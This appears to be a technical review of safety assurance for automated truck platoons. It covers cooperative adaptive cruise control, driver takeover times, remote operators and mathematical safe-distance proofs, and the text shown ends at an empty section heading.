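# Safety assurance for vehicle platoons that drive without human intervention

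## What a platoon is and what safety assurance must show

A platoon is a group of two or more vehicles that drive close together in a line while automatic control sets the speed of the followers and sometimes steers them. Most recent projects concern heavy trucks on motorways. The first vehicle is called the lead truck, and those behind it are following trucks. The trucks exchange data by vehicle-to-vehicle radio (V2V), so a following truck can begin to brake almost as soon as the truck ahead does. In the simplest platoons, a driver sits in every cab and can brake or steer at any moment. More ambitious designs have no driver in the following trucks, and the most ambitious have no driver in any truck. The safety argument for a platoon without drivers cannot rely on a person to correct the automation's errors.

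The California PATH programme at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on automated driving since 1986, and its early truck platoons ran at gaps as small as 3 to 6 m. The European project SARTRE began in 2009 and in 2012 ran a platoon of a lead truck and three automated cars on a public road in Spain. ENSEMBLE, a European project that ran from 2018 to 2022, brought the large truck makers together so that trucks of different brands could form one platoon.

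### How a following truck keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which truck makers already sell, uses a vehicle's own sensors to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) For Partially Automated Truck Platooning* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical arrangement on three Volvo trucks. A radar in the front bumper measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing, and a camera at the top of the windscreen confirms which vehicle the radar has picked up. A computer compares the measured distance with the desired one, then accelerates or brakes the truck. ACC reacts late because the truck ahead must already have slowed before the radar can register it, and processing the signal takes more time. These delays can add up along a line of trucks until light braking at the front becomes hard braking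 at the back. Engineers call a platoon string stable if such disturbances shrink as they pass down the line.

Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds V2V data to the radar and camera, so the following truck receives data on the motion of the truck ahead without waiting for its own sensors to detect a change. This allowed the PATH team to offer drivers gaps from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds under CACC, compared with 1.1 to 1.9 seconds under ACC. In a 64-mile run on a test track at 65 mph and the shortest setting, the third truck stayed within 1.2 m of its intended distance. Errors neither grew noticeably nor shrank much from truck to truck.

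A car cutting in between the trucks and a loss of radio messages are both ordinary events that interrupt this close following. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) for Truck Platooning* (Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues, 2015) recommends that in either case the affected truck rely on its own sensors and drop back to an ACC gap. When the PATH team had a car cut in on a Virginia motorway, the car roughly halved a 35 m gap, and the truck behind slowed by about 3 mph to widen it again. After the car left, the platoon took up to half a minute to recover its normal spacing. The driver remained responsible for braking if the system responded badly.

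The seconds in these settings are time gaps. A time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed, so the distance in metres is speed multiplied by time gap. At 90 km/h, which is 25 m/s, a gap of 1.5 s is 37.5 m and a gap of 0.3 s is 7.5 m. (Some older platoons held a fixed distance at all speeds. Nowakowski and colleagues reserve the word "platoon" for those and call a line of CACC trucks a "string", but ENSEMBLE uses "platoon" for trucks that keep a time gap as well.)

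Measuring the gap in seconds makes it easy to compare with reaction time. Suppose two trucks travel at speed *v* and brake equally hard to a standstill, but the follower starts braking *τ* seconds late. It then travels *v* × *τ* metres further than the truck ahead and hits it unless the gap was larger than this, so the time gap (the distance divided by *v*) must exceed *τ*. An attentive driver who needs one second to react can therefore avoid a collision at a gap of 1.5 s but not at 0.3 s. If the follower has weaker brakes, it needs a larger gap. For this reason, *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2022), which defined ENSEMBLE's kinds of platoon, gives no single minimum for automated following trucks. Its simulations produced gaps between 0.3 and 1.2 s on a dry road, depending on how well each truck and the one ahead could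 brake.

Operators want short gaps partly to save fuel, because a truck close behind another meets less air resistance. Shladover and colleagues measured savings of 6 to 7 per cent for the second truck and 9 to 11 per cent for the third at 65 mph, with gaps from 1.5 down to 0.6 s. The first truck saved no significant amount. ENSEMBLE found no improvement at 1.5 s, according to its official summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The results differ largely because Shladover and colleagues compared each truck with one driving alone, while ENSEMBLE used present-day traffic, in which trucks already follow one another at about that distance. A fleet would therefore save little fuel by platooning at gaps that a driver can supervise.

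Short gaps also free road space and discourage other drivers from cutting in. Wages matter more to fleet owners, however, and ENSEMBLE's economic analysis found a direct business case only for platoons with driverless following trucks, mainly because of the cost of drivers.

### Three ways to staff a platoon

With **a driver in every truck**, platooning is a form of driver assistance. ENSEMBLE built and demonstrated this version as the Platooning Support Function. Each driver steers, chooses the gap and checks that their truck is following the right one. The project first planned a gap of 0.8 s with the driver still responsible, but a preliminary hazard analysis rated that design ASIL D, the most demanding automotive safety rating. The project partners then chose a gap of about 1.5 s to give the driver time to react.

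When only the lead truck has a driver, the following trucks steer, accelerate and brake by themselves. The lead driver obeys the traffic rules and guides the platoon to its destination, much as if driving one very long vehicle, but is not responsible for the safety of the trucks behind. ENSEMBLE specified this version but did not build it because several of the automated functions it needs were not mature enough.

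With no driver at all, the automation in the lead truck must also read the signs, choose the lane and find the way. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets rules for fully automated vehicles, allows a remote operator to order a stop or to confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while it stands still, but not to drive the vehicle.

| Human task | Driver in every truck | Driver only in the lead truck | No driver at all |
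|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the system | Each driver watches their own truck | The lead driver has a display of the following trucks but is not their safety backup | On-board monitoring, possibly with a remote operator |
| Judging road and weather | Each driver widens the gap or leaves the platoon | The lead driver sets the speed; the following trucks must detect their own limits | Automation in every truck |
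| Taking over in an emergency | Each driver | Nobody in the following trucks | Nobody |
| Dealing with a breakdown | The driver of that truck | The lead driver, if the platoon reaches a parking area | Outside help |

The case in the last row is hard to handle in practice. In ENSEMBLE's plan for a faulty following truck, the platoon drives to a parking area, where the lead driver uses a screen to remove the truck from the platoon, parks it manually and calls for assistance before driving on with the remaining truck. If the faulty truck can only reach the hard shoulder, or has to stop in its lane, the others continue and leave it there with nobody on board until help comes.

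Much of the literature calls a platoon "autonomous" even when a person drives the lead truck. ENSEMBLE calls its version with a lead driver the Platooning Autonomous Function, while the project summary on CORDIS calls the same arrangement "semi-autonomous". Shladover and colleagues report that the media were tempted to call their trucks "driverless" although a driver was steering each one. Readers therefore need to check which trucks had drivers before treating a result as evidence about platoons without drivers.

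### What safety assurance means

Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. For example, a developer who proposes a gap of 0.5 s between trucks in a platoon has to argue that every following truck will stop in time, and support that argument with analysis and tests.

Safety assurance is documented in a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case therefore covers only that application and environment. ENSEMBLE's safety case, for example, was for testing and demonstrating its trucks with a driver in every cab, so it would not support a freight service with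 empty cabs.

Certification is a decision by an authority or assessor that a system meets stated safety requirements. In European type approval, for example, an authority assesses one type of automated driving system, and the manufacturer may then fit it to many vehicles. The 2022 regulation covers fully automated goods vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, which is the use ENSEMBLE envisaged. As first adopted, it omitted a common data format for multi-brand platoons because standardisation was unfinished.

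Every such approval refers to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds, traffic and other conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. ENSEMBLE's proposed ODD for driverless following trucks includes selected motorway routes, speeds up to 90 km/h, and traffic lights that can communicate with the platoon at every intersection and roundabout. It also requires the truck to be part of the platoon, a condition that doesn't apply to single vehicles. A following truck may be able to drive only behind its leader. If a red light or a slow car separates the two, the truck can leave its ODD even on a dry, empty road with all its equipment working.

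Safety assurance must treat two kinds of hazard separately. Functional safety is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a control unit that fails and stops commanding the brakes of a following truck. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) concerns the risk that remains when everything works as built but the system is not good enough for the situation. On a very tight roundabout, for instance, the truck ahead can move out of the radar's field of view even though the radar has no fault. The European regulation has a similar category, "operational safety", which also covers foreseeable mistakes by other road users. Redundant hardware helps when a control unit fails, but a second radar pointing the same way would not detect the truck on the roundabout either.

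When the automation can no longer continue, something or someone else has to act as the fallback. This can be the driver if every truck has one, but a driverless following truck has to rely on another part of its own equipment. A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to an acceptably safe condition. Willemsen and colleagues describe stops in a parking area, on the hard shoulder and, as a last resort, in the lane. Within a platoon, even a stop in the lane needs cooperation. The faulty truck first sends a message to the others, any truck behind it asks the leader for a lane change to get past, and only then does the faulty truck brake. This works only if the radio still works and there is time to use it. Remote control is another option, but Willemsen and colleagues think it realistic only once the truck has stopped, since operators would otherwise have to watch every vehicle all the time.

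### Evidence before release and evidence while driving

Engineers traditionally gather the evidence for a safety case before they release a vehicle, by analysing hazards, proving properties of the controller, running simulations and driving on test tracks. All of this evidence depends on assumptions about conditions on the road, such as how well the brakes will grip or how often radio messages will be lost. Engineers gather evidence during real journeys by measuring those same conditions.

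A manufacturer can collect such measurements from a whole fleet and report them to an authority, which the European regulation calls in-service monitoring and reporting. Over months, this shows whether a type of truck performs as the safety case predicted, but it can't help a platoon whose radio link is failing now. To respond while driving, the truck needs a runtime monitor, a component that uses the measurements to check whether stated conditions still hold and can, for example, trigger a larger gap. A runtime certificate makes a safety guarantee prepared at design time depend on such checks.

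Regulators have begun to ask for evidence from both before and after release. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to show before release that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and to monitor its performance afterwards. The drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation. One of the two texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July.

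Guidance for engineers does not yet cover platoons to the same degree. Hawkins and colleagues limit their guidance to assurance work before deployment of a single autonomous system, and do not explicitly address the added problems of collaborating systems. A driverless platoon is a set of collaborating systems, and the state of its radio link and brakes can change during a journey.

This leaves three questions. Why is it harder to show that a platoon is safe once nobody on board can step in? How do its safety guarantees fail when it leaves the conditions it was designed for? Should part of certification happen while the vehicles are driving?

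## Experiments on drivers as the backup

A driver in a following truck makes a platoon safer only if they can act before a collision. The protection lost by removing that driver depends on how quickly drivers take back control and how much time the gap between trucks allows them.

### How long drivers take

*Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021) reports the most detailed measurements, from a moving truck simulator in the Netherlands. Twenty-two professional drivers sat in the second truck of a two-truck platoon at 80 km/h, with a time gap of 0.8 s, while the automation steered and controlled the speed. Depending on the run, they watched the road for four minutes, used a hand-held tablet for eight minutes, or rested with their eyes closed for eight minutes. They then received a message and a sound as the request to take over, and pressed a button when they felt ready. Zhang split the delay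 into the time before and the time after the driver's hands began to move towards the wheel. The mean times were as follows.

| Driver's activity beforehand | Request to first hand movement | Hand movement to button press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.78 s | 1.67 s | 2.45 s |
| Using a hand-held tablet | 0.91 s | 4.61 s | 5.53 s |
| Resting with eyes closed | 1.89 s | 3.53 s | 5.42 s |

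Most of the delay came from getting into position. Drivers had to put the tablet away, and some who had leaned back to rest had to adjust the seat first. They took over within 8.5 s in 95 per cent of the runs, but the slowest needed more than 11 s.

Zhang repeated the experiment with another group of drivers and mounted the tablet on the centre console, which shortened the takeover after tablet use by about 2.8 s. Some drivers in the eyes-closed runs were still very slow, with the longest takeover lasting 13.3 s. All the extreme delays in both groups came from drivers who had been resting and seemed to have fallen asleep.

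Zhang let the drivers take as long as they liked, so these figures do not measure how fast a driver can react in an emergency. In other runs, which came closer to an emergency, the lead truck braked at 5 m/s² for two seconds, either immediately after the driver had taken over or three seconds later. On average, drivers pressed the brake 1.0 to 1.2 s after the brake lights came on. Only one driver, who had been resting with eyes closed, hit the truck ahead. The conditions favoured the drivers, because they had all just answered a request to take over and were already in control of the truck.

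### What a gap of 0.3 s allows

Suppose two trucks travel at 90 km/h with a time gap of 0.3 s, which is 7.5 m. The truck ahead brakes at 5 m/s². The automation in the follower fails to respond, so the follower holds its speed until its driver acts. If the driver needs 1.8 s to react, the gap closes in that time by

½ × 5 × 1.8² = 8.1 m.

This is more than the 7.5 m available. The trucks collide after about 1.7 s, when the follower is still at full speed, about 31 km/h faster than the truck ahead.

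A somewhat quicker driver would also collide, because the gap keeps shrinking after the follower starts to brake, until the two speeds match. In Zhang's braking runs, the lead truck slowed by 10 m/s. A follower that brakes just as hard but *τ* seconds later loses 10 × *τ* metres of gap, or 11 m for a typical delay of 1.1 s. The drivers avoided a collision with a time gap of 0.8 s, which is nearly 18 m at 80 km/h. With a time gap of 0.3 s, they would have had less than 7 m and would have hit the truck ahead.

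Zhang also tested a sudden handover at 0.3 s in the first group's last run. After about five minutes of automated following, a warning returned control to the driver and the lead truck swerved out of the lane, exposing a stationary truck 200 m ahead. The drivers had been told to stay attentive, and none of them crashed. On average, they first braked or steered after 2.7 s behind an ordinary truck and after 2.9 s behind one with a simulated rear screen showing the road ahead.

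That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the lead truck swerved instead of braking. Zhang puts the time before impact at about 6.5 s. Had the lead truck braked at 5 m/s² while the follower held its speed, the trucks would have collided after 1.6 s. Brake lights might have prompted a faster response than the warning did, but even the 1.1 s reaction time from the earlier runs would have been too slow. No run in these experiments combined a 0.3 s gap with hard braking by the lead truck, so this conclusion rests on measured reaction times and arithmetic.

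At a gap of 0.3 s, even an alert driver cannot serve as a backup against sudden hard braking, so the automation has to handle it alone whether or not anyone is in the cab. Removing the driver therefore takes away little protection against such braking at this gap. It takes away much more at ENSEMBLE's gap of 1.5 s, which leaves an attentive driver time to brake.

### Attention and fatigue during long drives

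Drivers who only supervise also tend to look away. Before the sudden handover, those behind an ordinary truck looked at the road 62 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when driving manually. They spent much of the remaining time looking out of the left window. The screen on the lead truck raised the figure to 73 per cent. Drivers behind it braked less sharply but no sooner. With only 10 and 12 drivers in the two groups, however, a small difference in timing could easily have gone unnoticed.

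In *Driver behaviour and driver experience of partial and fully automated truck platooning*, Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund (2017) studied longer drives in a Swedish simulator, where 24 male truck drivers each completed three 45-minute runs at about 82 km/h. They drove one run with ordinary cruise control. In the other two they followed a truck at 10 m, roughly 0.4 s, steering themselves in one and leaving everything to the automation in the other. Full automation raised their sleepiness by 1.4 points on a nine-point scale compared with cruise control. Steering seemed to delay sleepiness without preventing it. It was also harder work than usual, as drivers made about eight more steering corrections a minute with a trailer filling their view.

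Some of this sleepiness may have come from the blocked view, since the cruise-control run had no truck 10 m ahead. Hjälmdahl and colleagues report that drivers felt more aware of the situation in a platoon, but this result is hard to interpret because they read higher scores on the companion trust scale as meaning less trust. If the awareness scale runs the same way, drivers felt less aware. The experiment included no emergency takeovers.

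In the German EDDI trial, two-truck platoons ran on the A9 motorway between Nuremberg and Munich from June 2018 as part of the logistics company DB Schenker's normal operations. Deutsche Bahn's *EDDI* (2019) reports that researchers from Fresenius University of Applied Sciences accompanied the ten drivers and recorded their brain activity and eye movements. The recordings showed few abnormalities, according to MAN Truck & Bus' *EDDI* (2019), a summary by the truck maker that took part. The trucks covered about 35,000 test kilometres with 15 to 21 m between them, and the drivers praised the comfort and the general sense of safety, as eeNews Europe's *Practical test proves advantages of platooning* reported. At 80 km/h, that gap is roughly 0.7 to 0.9 s.

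In MAN Truck & Bus' *Platooning in the logistics industry*, the partners concluded that linked trucks are safe and technically reliable on German motorways. The trial is weaker evidence that drivers can serve as a backup. Brain and eye recordings can indicate whether a driver is alert, but an alert driver may still have too little time to brake.

ENSEMBLE's simulator study doesn't fill this gap because it examined how other road users behave when they meet a platoon, according to the project's list of results in CORDIS's *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand pLatooning for Europe*. The project studied its own truck drivers through interviews and video recordings made during road tests.

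### Tasks that leave time for a person

Drivers do much besides emergency braking. They slow down for snow, find a way through road works and deal with breakdowns, and in many of these cases they have tens of seconds or several minutes to act. Nearly all of Zhang's first group took over within 8.5 s, during which a truck at 80 km/h covers about 190 m. A warning one kilometre before road works would give the driver 45 s at that speed. The drivers were holding their lane and speed steadily within about 20 s of taking over, and over the next minute or so they widened the gap to roughly 2.7 s.

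With that much notice, a person who is awake can be a useful backup. Researchers are still studying how much notice automated vehicles in general should give, for example in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026). For some of these tasks, the person can be in a different truck, since a lead driver who sees snow ahead can slow the whole platoon.

### The case for a driver in the lead truck

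In *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping a professional driver in the lead truck while the trucks behind drive themselves. Automated trucks handle common motorway situations well, they write, but still struggle with rare ones that their training data did not cover, such as debris falling from another vehicle or an unexpected construction zone. In winter, snow hides lane markings and scatters laser scanner signals, and black ice can look like dry road. Many remote routes also have poor radio coverage and long waits for help. An automated truck that stops on the shoulder because it cannot continue becomes a hazard to other traffic, whereas an experienced driver might find a safe way to keep going.

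Driving would be easier for trucks that follow such a driver. Developers could train and test the same equipment in a platoon before letting those trucks drive alone. Lu and colleagues also expect the public to accept the technology more readily if people can see a driver in front.

Lu and colleagues' own crash data give this argument little support. From official investigations and news reports, they collected data on 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026. They attribute 31 (58.5 per cent) to truck drivers and 13 to other road users. Mechanical failure and bad weather each account for less than a tenth. They use these figures mainly to show why trucks need automation, which is hard to reconcile with a proposal to keep a human in charge of the lead truck.

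The crash figures can't show whether platoons are safer with or without a lead driver, because the sample contains no platoons. It also includes only serious crashes, with no figure for how many kilometres trucks drove without one, so it gives no crash rate. Nearly all trucks on the road have human drivers, so human error could be the most common cause of crashes even if those drivers were very safe.

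Some of the individual crashes are more informative than the percentages. Among those attributed to inexperience and poor judgement, Lu and colleagues list a truck that crossed the centre line on an icy road in Michigan and another that aquaplaned in Texas. They also describe tired drivers who ran into slow or stationary traffic. Ice is one of the conditions in which they most want a human driving the lead truck, but a lead driver who takes an icy bend too fast may bring several following trucks into it moments later.

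Lu and colleagues could reasonably reply that crash reports record drivers' failures but omit the far more numerous journeys on which a driver slowed for ice or understood a road worker's gesture. Automatic emergency braking, which is not affected by fatigue, could also catch lapses by the lead driver they propose, while the driver dealt with unfamiliar situations. The lead driver would still be driving, so the job differs from the passive supervision that made simulator drivers sleepy, although it includes the extra task of watching the trucks behind.

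This reply works only if the driver and the automation tend to fail in different situations, and both can miss black ice, for example. Testing the claim would require crash or near-miss rates for platoons with and without a lead driver on the same routes in similar weather, which Lu and colleagues do not provide. Even if they are right, the lead driver helps by judging conditions and choosing a safe speed. The driver cannot step in when a following truck fails to brake at a gap of 0.3 s, so their description of the driver as an "immediate fallback" does not apply to emergencies in the trucks behind.

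### Remote operators as a substitute

A person in a control centre could take over some of the slower tasks instead. Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues built such a system for a delivery vehicle in Hamburg (*Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery*, 2023). An on-board runtime monitor, which they call a dependability cage, calculates the area that must stay clear around the vehicle, uses laser scanners to look for obstacles there, and checks that the camera images are valid. If it finds a violation, the vehicle stops by itself and reports the problem to a remote operator, who sees live camera and laser data.

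The operator can then allow the vehicle to continue at limited speed with a smaller clear area around it, drive it remotely, or ask someone nearby to help. After an emergency stop, only the operator can select the next driving mode. In the demonstration, a parked car narrowed the route and the vehicle stopped one metre short of it. The operator judged the passage wide enough and selected the slower mode, and the vehicle then drove through.

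The vehicle had already stopped before the operator decided anything. This matters because a truck at 90 km/h travels 25 m in each second it takes for images to reach the control centre, a person to interpret them and a command to travel back. In the braking example the trucks touch after 1.7 s, and even drivers already at the wheel reacted too slowly for a gap that short. Lu and colleagues note that the Canadian developer Waabi rejects real-time remote control because of this delay and uses remote staff only for high-level guidance.

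Aslam and colleagues give no figures for the delay in their own system. They tested it on a closed site with a local wireless network, a much easier setting than a motorway with patchy coverage. An operator in the control centre also depends on the vehicle's sensors. If a truck stops because snow has covered its cameras, the operator cannot see the road through them either.

Their control centre can display a whole fleet, but the demonstration used one vehicle, so it did not test what happens when several need help at once. This is likely in a platoon, because all the trucks reach the same ice, road works or radio dead spot within seconds of one another. Suppose a snow shower stops three driverless trucks and one operator needs four minutes to assess and release each. The third truck then waits eight minutes before the operator starts on it, possibly in a live traffic lane. If the trucks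 are in line, the operator may also have to release the front one first, even if another is in greater danger. More operators would shorten the wait, but keeping one ready for every truck would use up much of the saving in wages.

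## Mathematical proofs of safe platooning and their assumptions

At a time gap of 0.3 s, the automation must handle hard braking on its own, so its developers must show that every following truck will stop in time. Test drives help, but they can cover only a limited number of combinations of speed, gap and braking. A mathematical proof can cover every combination that meets its assumptions.

A proof of safe platooning shows that a bad event, usually a collision between two of the trucks, cannot happen if the proof's assumptions about the brakes, sensors, radio and software hold. If an assumption is false, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer rules out a collision.

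### The safe distance between two trucks

A short calculation shows how much can depend on one assumption. Two trucks drive at the same speed *v*. The lead truck brakes at a constant rate *bL* until it stops, and the follower starts to brake *t* seconds later at a constant rate *bF*.

A vehicle that brakes at rate *b* from speed *v* travels *v*² / (2*b*) before it stops, so the truck ahead travels *v*² / (2*bL*). The follower travels *v* × *t* before its brakes act and *v*² / (2*bF*) afterwards. It stops short of the truck ahead if the initial gap is larger than the difference between the two stopping distances:

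*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*bF*) − *v*² / (2*bL*).

At 25 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s, the first term is 5 m. If both trucks brake at 6 m/s², the other two terms cancel and 5 m is enough. If the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 62.5 m to stop once its brakes act, while the truck ahead needs 52.1 m, so the safe distance rises to 15.4 m.

An engineer who assumes equal brakes can therefore prove that a gap of 7.5 m, or 0.3 s, is safe. At the same gap, the weaker follower hits the truck ahead about 3 s after that truck starts to brake, at a closing speed of 4 m/s. The gap is long enough only if the follower brakes at 5.73 m/s² or more, which is less than 5 per cent below the assumed rate. A faster radio link would not prevent the collision, because the weaker follower needs 10.4 m even with no delay.

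| Situation | Truck ahead brakes at | Follower brakes at | Safe distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal brakes | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 5.0 m |
| Follower slightly weaker | 6 m/s² | 5.73 m/s² | 7.5 m |
| Follower clearly weaker | 6 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| The last pair on a road that halves both rates | 3 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 25.8 m |

Ordinary conditions can cause differences of this size. Mair and Althoff (2023) point out in *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* that a truck's mass varies greatly with its load and affects how well it can brake. Lygeros and Lynch (2000), in *Conditions for Safe Deceleration of Strings of Vehicles*, list worn brakes and tyres, hot brakes, weather and terrain as other causes. If a wet road reduces the braking of two equal trucks equally, the safe distance stays at 5 m, but the wet road magnifies any existing difference between trucks,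 as the last row of the table shows.

The order of the trucks also matters. The formula is exact when the follower brakes no harder than the truck ahead, because the gap then keeps shrinking until the follower stops. If the follower brakes harder, the trucks come closest while both are still moving, and the formula gives too small a distance. When the truck that brakes at 5 m/s² leads and the one that brakes at 6 m/s² follows, a separate calculation gives a safe distance of only 0.6 m.

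### From two vehicles to a whole platoon

Some early proofs ruled out only certain collisions. A 1997 case study derived from the California PATH project dealt with one platoon closing up on another in the same lane. It gave conditions under which the rear platoon would never hit the front one faster than a set speed, whatever the front one did.

Lygeros and Lynch used a similar definition for a line of cars 1 or 2 m apart whose first car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. They called the line safe if no two cars hit each other with a speed difference above 3 m/s. They found that no collision occurs if there is no delay and each car brakes at least as hard as the one in front. With realistic differences between cars, however, they report that some combinations collide at more than 3 m/s when the line travels at 25 m/s with gaps of 1 m, a delay of 0.05 s and braking rates between 4.41 and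 9.32 m/s².

The limit for two cars follows from basic kinematics. If the follower's braking rate is lower than the leader's by Δ, and the gap between them is *F*, they make contact at a closing speed of √(2Δ*F*). To keep this speed at or below 3 m/s with a gap of 1 m, Δ must not exceed 4.5 m/s². The limit falls to 2.25 m/s² for three cars and to 1.125 m/s² for five or more cars at 25 m/s.

The limit falls for longer platoons because collisions pass speed forward. When two cars of equal mass collide without losing energy, they exchange speeds. The middle car of three can therefore hit the first at the speed the last car brought, and the last car had twice the distance to build up a speed difference. Lygeros and Lynch considered the limit reasonable for two cars but rather restrictive for longer platoons, even on a perfect road.

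By the same arithmetic, very short gaps can make collisions gentler. The truck in the earlier example, with a 7.5 m gap and brakes weaker by 1 m/s², hits the truck ahead at 4 m/s, which is above the limit. At a gap of 1 m, it would hit at about 2 m/s. Most later work counts any contact as a failure, which avoids the question of how hard a collision may be.

### String stability and collisions

Proofs about platoons often concern string stability, which means that small disturbances fade as they pass from truck to truck. This happens, for example, when each truck responds to gentle braking ahead by braking slightly more gently itself. A string-stable platoon can still crash. If the truck ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower's controller requests the same from brakes that can deliver only 5 m/s², the follower may hit it. A line of vehicles can also avoid collisions without being string stable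 if the gaps are wide enough for each driver to brake harder than the one in front.

*Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger, 2026) sets out to prove both properties for vehicles with limited braking and engine force. It builds on an earlier proof that assumed a vehicle could always produce the force its controller requested. This assumption is most likely to fail in an emergency stop, when the proof is most needed.

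Their controller needs no radio. It uses the distance to the vehicle ahead, the vehicle's own speed and the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. When the follower is faster, the controller adds a braking distance to the required gap, based on the weakest brakes in the platoon minus the worst assumed effect of slopes and other disturbances. If a heavy vehicle cannot accelerate fast enough to keep up, the controller temporarily lets the gap grow. It makes no such allowance for braking, so the minimum distance still applies during a full stop.

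The proof requires long gaps between vehicles. In one simulated platoon that meets all its conditions, the speed stays below 10 m/s and the vehicles keep a time gap of at least 5 s. In another, which is closer to real platooning, the vehicles start at 18 m/s with a basic time gap of 1.1 s. The theorem would require a time gap of more than 385.7 s, or almost 7 km at that speed. The vehicles in this simulation do not collide, but the smallest gap between them is only 0.3 m.

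Trakas and colleagues explain that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it combines the worst value of every quantity even when no single vehicle has them all. Shorter gaps may therefore be safe even though the proof does not cover them. The evidence for the second platoon is a set of simulations, and a different braking pattern could use up the last 0.3 m.

Their version of string stability is also fairly weak. It requires each vehicle's speed to stay within the range of speeds of the vehicle ahead, plus a fixed allowance. In the slow platoon, this allowance is at least 1.4 m/s by their formula. The allowances can add up along the line, so the theorem does not show that a disturbance fades before it reaches the last vehicle.

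*Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance* (2025) relaxes the assumption that all vehicles are identical. It first proves that no collisions occur in a virtual platoon, which exists only as a calculation for the real vehicles to track. The real vehicles track it imperfectly, so the paper derives further conditions under which they also avoid collisions. Its bound on the tracking error contains the square root of the number of vehicles, which suggests that longer platoons may need larger margins.

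Vehicles joining a platoon have not yet settled at their normal distance. For this phase, *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) calculates every combination of gap and speeds from which a follower can avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible. It then extends the result from the first pair to the whole platoon. The calculation still requires the vehicles' braking limits as inputs.

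*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) illustrates how assuming identical vehicles can make a design look better than it is. In its numerical analysis of emergency braking, the smallest gaps stopped shrinking behind the first vehicle to brake at its physical limit, regardless of the controller or platoon length. The paper attributes this to the identical vehicles in the model and concludes that, on real roads, differences in brakes and tyre grip set the lower limit on spacing. The study had too few test vehicles to investigate these differences.

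### Checking an escape at every step

A fixed safe distance has to allow for the worst case throughout a journey. Mair and Althoff instead recalculate the safe distance while the truck drives, a method called online verification. It works with any speed controller because it checks each command separately before the truck carries it out.

In the simulations, the controller proposes a new acceleration every 0.1 s. The following truck's computer predicts what would happen if the truck applied that acceleration for 0.1 s and then braked fully to a standstill, assuming that the truck ahead brakes fully from the present moment. The proposal passes if the follower would never touch the truck ahead and would stop within its sensor range, which is 200 m in the simulations.

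Each successful check also shows that the truck will still be able to brake fully and safely 0.1 s later, so a safe manoeuvre remains available if the next proposal fails its check. Mair and Althoff call this stored manoeuvre a fail-safe trajectory. The truck is safe at the start because it is standing still, and each successful check extends that safety by one step.

When a check fails, a fallback controller searches for the highest acceleration that still passes. It brakes fully only if it finds none, because full braking after every failed check would be harsh.

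The computer cannot get exact values for either truck's position and speed, so it uses intervals that should contain them. It compares the furthest forward the follower could be with the furthest back the truck ahead could be. Mair and Althoff prove that these bounds hold on a road whose gradient changes, provided the measurements lie within the stated intervals.

#### What the radio contributes

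If the truck ahead has not sent its braking limit, the method has to assume that the truck could brake extremely hard. Mair and Althoff use 12 m/s² as the worst case. By the formula above, ignoring air resistance, a follower that brakes at 5 m/s² with a delay of 0.2 s would then need a gap of about 41 m at 25 m/s. Once the truck ahead has sent its true limit of 6 m/s², a gap of 15.4 m is enough.

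Setting a common braking limit for both trucks can shorten this distance further. If the truck with the stronger brakes brakes no harder than 5 m/s², the trucks again need only 5 m between them. However, that truck then takes 62.5 m instead of 52.1 m to stop, so it must leave more room behind the traffic in front of it.

A lost message must not leave two trucks using different values for the braking limit. Before raising its limit, a truck therefore asks the truck behind and waits for confirmation that the gap between them is large enough. If the request or the reply gets lost, the old limit stays in force. Before lowering its limit, a truck checks its own distance to the vehicle ahead. Mair and Althoff prove that these changes are safe even if messages arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all.

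The method was tested only in simulation. In the first scenario, two trucks with maximum braking of 5 and 6 m/s² approached a slower vehicle, which then braked fully. The ordinary controller aimed for a time gap of 0.3 s and often proposed accelerations that failed the check for the rear truck, as the formula predicts if the truck with weaker brakes was behind. The fallback controller then took over, usually braking at less than 1 m/s², and no vehicles collided.

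In the second scenario, three trucks and two cars agreed on a common limit within about 5 s and reduced the gaps between them. When the vehicle with the weakest brakes later left the platoon, the others agreed on a higher limit. No vehicles collided when the leader came to a full stop. Each step took less than 80 ms to calculate, within the 100 ms available.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

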